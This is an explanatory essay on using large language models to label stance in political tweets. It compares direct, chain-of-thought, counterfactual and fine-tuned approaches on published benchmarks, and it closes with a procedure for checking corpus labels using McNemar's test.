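A model asked to choose from a set of labels may still answer with something else. For P-Stance, a dataset of tweets about American politicians, Nguyen and Kim offered only "FAVOR" and "AGAINST" and asked for a single word. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 80.9%, but its macro-F1 was only 53.8. With two labels of similar frequency, these scores should be close, but macro-F1 is almost exactly two-thirds of accuracy. This suggests that some answers fell outside the label set and that the scoring program averaged in a third label with an F1 of zero. One such answer per politician would be enough to lower macro-F1 this much.

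Software can prevent such answers by blocking, as the model writes, every continuation that wouldn't lead to an allowed label. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash filled in a stance field with a fixed format and returned a valid label for all 5,590 texts. A format can also include a free-text field for reasons before the label. But restricting the output can't reduce neutral answers when "neutral" is an allowed label.

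For those tasks, the prompt can define when "neutral" applies. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 8 prompts to find a way to label the stance of AI-written texts on political issues, using 500 texts they had labeled by hand. The macro-F1 of Llama-3.1 70B ranged from 0.62 to 0.77 depending on the prompt. They chose a prompt that defines every label and has the model answer with the label alone. Neutral covers plain description and a roughly balanced mix of pros and cons, but not texts that clearly lean either way.

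The eight prompts differ in other ways, so the definitions may not explain the gain, and a different prompt worked best for gpt-3.5-turbo. A useful definition for tweets might limit "neutral" to those from which a typical reader couldn't infer the writer's side. The definition should match the rule the human annotators followed, or the model can be marked wrong for following its instructions.

One can also let the model reason freely and then force a choice in a second call, as Nguyen and Kim did for P-Stance using Kojima and colleagues' two-call procedure. The second call adds only a few words of output. However, if the rationale ends with the conclusion that the stance is unclear, the forced label may be little better than a guess.

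### When forcing a choice distorts the result

Forcing a model to choose a side can raise its score on a two-label benchmark but still misrepresent public opinion. Suppose that, of 1,000 tweets about a policy, 250 support it, 350 oppose it and 400 take no side. A model that has to choose might label 70% of those 400 "against". Even if it labelled the other 600 correctly, the measured opposition would be 63%, whereas the true figure is 35% of all the tweets, or 58% of those that take a side.

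*Mind the Gap* (2026) shows how often a forced choice can hide an answer that takes no side, though it studied models' own preferences. When 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. But offering a neutral option can also cause problems. Radharapu and colleagues found that it made GPT-4o far more neutral on some questions.

The meaning of a single middle option is also unclear. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites survey research in which middle categories introduced ambiguity instead of measuring neutrality. Opinion researchers would do better to give each meaning of "neutral" its own label, as *NaijaSenti* does. They could then ask which way each unclear text leans and store that answer separately, much as pollsters do with undecided voters.

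### Arguing for every label

Counterfactual prompting makes the model consider each label before it chooses. Weinzierl and Harabagiu (2024), in *Tree-of-Counterfactual Prompting for Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, used three phases:

1. For each text, a program creates three versions of the task. They assume that the author accepts the target, rejects it or takes no stance.
2. In a separate call for each version, the model explains step by step why the assumed label might be right.
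3. In a fourth call, the model sees all three explanations, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, and chooses a label.

They compared this with a direct prompt and an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, both without examples. The table gives macro-F1 over the two labels that take a side. The published precision and recall show how often the model chose each of those labels, and the neutral shares are the remainder, which includes the roughly 1% of posts that GPT-4 refused to process.

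| Posts and model | F1, direct | F1, chain-of-thought | F1, counterfactual | Neutral, direct | Neutral, chain-of-thought | Neutral, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016, GPT-3.5 | 56.2 | 62.8 | 69.4 | 59% | 51% | 39% |
| SemEval-2016, GPT-4 | 67.9 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 42% | 55% | 49% |
| Covid vaccines, GPT-3.5 | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 52% | 48% | 36% |
| Covid vaccines, GPT-4 | 62.5 | 71.3 | 79.1 | 50% | 41% | 38% |

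Only 18% of the SemEval tweets and 16% of the vaccine posts have neutral gold labels, and every prompt produced far more neutral answers than that. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting increased the excess for GPT-4 on SemEval but reduced it in the other three cases. It can therefore shift models other than gpt-3.5-turbo toward neutral, but it doesn't always do so.

Counterfactual prompting had the highest F1 every time and always gave fewer neutral answers than ordinary reasoning. This counts somewhat against the idea that weighing both sides leads a model to "neutral", since counterfactual prompting requires the model to do so. Weinzierl and Harabagiu think ordinary reasoning does worse because the model commits too early to one line of argument.

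The F1 gain is misleading for GPT-4 on SemEval, though. Compared with the direct prompt, counterfactual prompting raised recall on tweets in favor from 36% to 73% but lowered it from 78% to 56% on tweets against, which are more than twice as common. It got 837 of the 1,249 tweets right. The direct prompt got at least about 834 right and possibly as many as 893, while ordinary reasoning got at most about 781. Counterfactual prompting therefore recovered much of the accuracy lost with ordinary reasoning, but did little or no better than simply asking for the label. On the vaccine posts, it was more accurate than the direct prompt, at 68% compared with at most 55%.

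Most of GPT-4's remaining errors were wrong neutral answers, which made up 74% of its errors on SemEval tweets against the target and 81% on tweets in favor. Weinzierl and Harabagiu found that the model strongly tended to avoid assigning a stance on sensitive subjects such as abortion, and they suspect safety training is the cause.

#### Reflecting on the arguments

*Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge* (2026) extends the method in a system called KIRP. The model writes an argument for each of four labels, with "irrelevant" separate from "neutral", and then checks each argument for logical flaws. Finally, it rewrites key parts of the text so that the assumed label would fit, which draws attention to the words that decide the stance. A smaller trained classifier uses the results to decide, in order, whether the text is relevant, whether it takes a side, and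 which side it takes.

The table compares KIRP with two ways of prompting DeepSeek-V4. Scores are F1.

| Dataset | Chain-of-thought | Counterfactual | KIRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | 81.74 | 83.91 | 84.05 |
| Company mergers | 81.29 | 83.31 | 84.99 |
| Japanese tweets | 71.90 | 74.50 | 79.18 |

On SemEval, KIRP's extra components barely improved on counterfactual prompting. They helped more on the Japanese tweets, which the researchers collected themselves. There, removing any one of the three reasoning stages lowered the score to between 72.1 and 75.2, while ordinary chain-of-thought in the same system scored 75.0, so the stages seem to help only when used together. The comparison doesn't include a direct prompt, so it can't show whether this reasoning works better than just asking for the label.

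KIRP can also misclassify a neutral text. One tweet mocked Donald Trump's business credentials without supporting Kamala Harris. The model identified the sarcasm but still labeled the tweet as supporting Trump, partly on the assumption that the writer must back one of the two.

### Revising the steps with hard examples

Instead of reasoning about each text from scratch, a model can follow written steps that apply to the whole task. Du, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Task-Level Thinking Steps Help Large Language Models for Challenging Classification Task*, had one model write and improve those steps for another:

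1. The researchers find one labeled text per label that the model gets wrong.
2. GPT-4, as the teacher, writes general steps for the task.
3. gpt-3.5-turbo, as the student, applies the steps to a hard text.
4. If the answer is wrong, the teacher analyzes the error and revises the steps, up to five times per text.
5. The student tries several successful revisions on the earlier hard texts, and the program keeps the best one.

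The last step helps prevent shortcuts such as "If you are not sure, choose (B)", which could correct the answer for one hard text but cause errors on many others. Leaving it out lowered the score on the stance task by 5.3 points.

The table gives F1 for gpt-3.5-turbo on 500 SemEval tweets. The examples in the last two columns are the three hard texts.

| Prompt | No examples | Examples with labels | Examples with reasons |
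|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.5 | 50.0 | |
| "Let's think step by step" | 47.6 | 51.1 | 37.2 |
| First draft of the steps | 41.7 | 36.1 | 40.4 |
| Revised steps | 52.4 | 56.4 | 60.3 |

Without examples, the revised steps scored 10.9 points higher than the direct prompt and 4.8 points higher than the bare instruction. The first draft was no better than the direct prompt, so the gain came from the revisions. With GPT-4 as the student, the revised steps scored 66.8, compared with 41.8 for the bare instruction.

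Part of the gain may come from hints about the test topics. The final steps include a note that support for a woman's right to choose implies a stance in favor of legal abortion, one of SemEval's targets. They also include an instruction to choose "none" if the text is irrelevant to the subject. Both hints could reduce wrong neutral answers, but Du and colleagues don't report how often the model chose each label.

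The table also shows that explanations written by the model can lower F1. Under the bare instruction, adding them to the hard examples reduced it from 51.1 to 37.2. For a tweet that opposes atheism, gpt-3.5-turbo explained the correct label by writing that "against" was "the closest to the opposite of 'favor'". A person should read such explanations before putting them in a prompt.

### Fine-tuning and background information

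Fine-tuning requires more hand-labeled texts, but a few hundred are sometimes enough. In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) used 250 tweets about Joe Biden and 250 about Donald Trump to fine-tune models that score stance from −1 to 1, then tested the models on other tweets that two people had scored. The fine-tuned GPT models had the highest correlations with the human scores, but GPT-4o's advantage over few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts was often not statistically significant.

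Their chain-of-thought prompt is unusual because the model scores the text, explains the score, and then scores the text again with the explanation in view. Researchers can compare the two scores to see what the reasoning changed. The numerical scale has no neutral label, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning reduces neutral answers.

A fine-tuned model may also do poorly on new subjects. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had a macro-F1 of 79.9 on VAST, slightly above the 78.1 for GPT-5.6, which had no task-specific training. On the Chinese conversations, whose test targets never appear in the training data, the fine-tuned model scored 60.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 73.6.

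Background information usually doesn't help with implied stances. In Nguyen and Kim's experiment, macro-F1 fell by up to 15.7 points with Wikipedia text about the target, up to 18.3 with web search results, and up to 27.9 with text the researchers had deliberately slanted. Models tended to adopt the stance of the added text instead of the tweet's. Longer background text didn't make "none" more common, so a longer prompt alone doesn't seem to push models toward neutral.

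Chain-of-thought prompting didn't fix this, even though the prompts told the model not to adopt the background text's stance automatically. Fine-tuning helped more. Before fine-tuning, the background text lowered macro-F1 in 31 of 48 combinations of target, model and type of information. After three rounds of training, the text still lowered it in 25, but the average loss fell from 2.2 points to about half a point.

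### Checking the labels in a corpus

None of these results guarantees that a prompt will work on a new collection of texts. Anyone labeling a corpus can check this directly:

1. Draw a random sample of a few hundred texts and have two people label it. Röttger and colleagues used 500 texts, with a third person to resolve disagreements.
2. Run the direct and step-by-step prompts on the sample, with the same model, label definitions and label order. Record unusable answers separately from neutral ones.
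3. Compare the neutral share under each prompt with the share in the human labels.
4. Make a confusion matrix for each prompt to see which texts became neutral.
5. Test whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.
6. Label the whole corpus with both prompts and see whether the conclusion changes.

McNemar's test suits the fifth step because both prompts label the same texts. It ignores texts that both prompts get right or both get wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only the direct prompt gets right and $c$ the number that only the step-by-step prompt gets right. If the prompts were equally accurate, $b$ and $c$ should be similar. The test statistic is

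$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Here is an invented example with 400 tweets.

| | Step-by-step right | Step-by-step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct right | 250 | 50 |
| Direct wrong | 26 | 74 |

The direct prompt is 75% accurate and the step-by-step prompt 69%. The statistic is (50 − 26)² / (50 + 26) = 7.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.6%. A test that treated the results as two separate samples would give about 6% and miss the difference. (If $b + c$ is below about 25, an exact binomial test is better.)

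The test can sometimes be conclusive even without results for each text. On Chuang's abortion tweets, the direct prompt gave 133 correct answers and the step-by-step prompt gave 97, so $b - c$ is 36. The sum $b + c$ is at most 230, which it would reach only if no tweet was classified correctly under both prompts. The statistic is therefore at least 36² / 230 = 5.6, so the loss of accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.

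The same formula works for neutral answers if $b$ counts the texts that only one prompt labels neutral and $c$ counts those that only the other does. This version needs no human labels, so one can run it on the whole corpus.

McNemar's test assumes that the texts are independent, which is doubtful when many share a target or an author. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* deals with this by resampling whole targets 5,000 times and recalculating the difference between two models each time. That method also works for macro-F1, which McNemar's test doesn't cover.

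For the last step, suppose the two prompts give these results on the whole corpus.

| Prompt | Favor | Against | Neutral | Against, among texts that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30% | 50% | 20% | 62.5% |
| Step-by-step | 26% | 44% | 30% | 62.9% |

The conclusion that opposition outweighs support holds under both prompts, but the claim that half of the texts oppose the policy doesn't.

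The hand-labeled sample can help correct such an estimate. If people labeled 40% of the model's neutral answers in the sample "against", about 40% of its neutral answers in the corpus should count as "against" too, and likewise for every other combination of labels. The corrected estimates from the two prompts should be similar. If they still differ by more than chance would explain, the sample probably doesn't represent the corpus.
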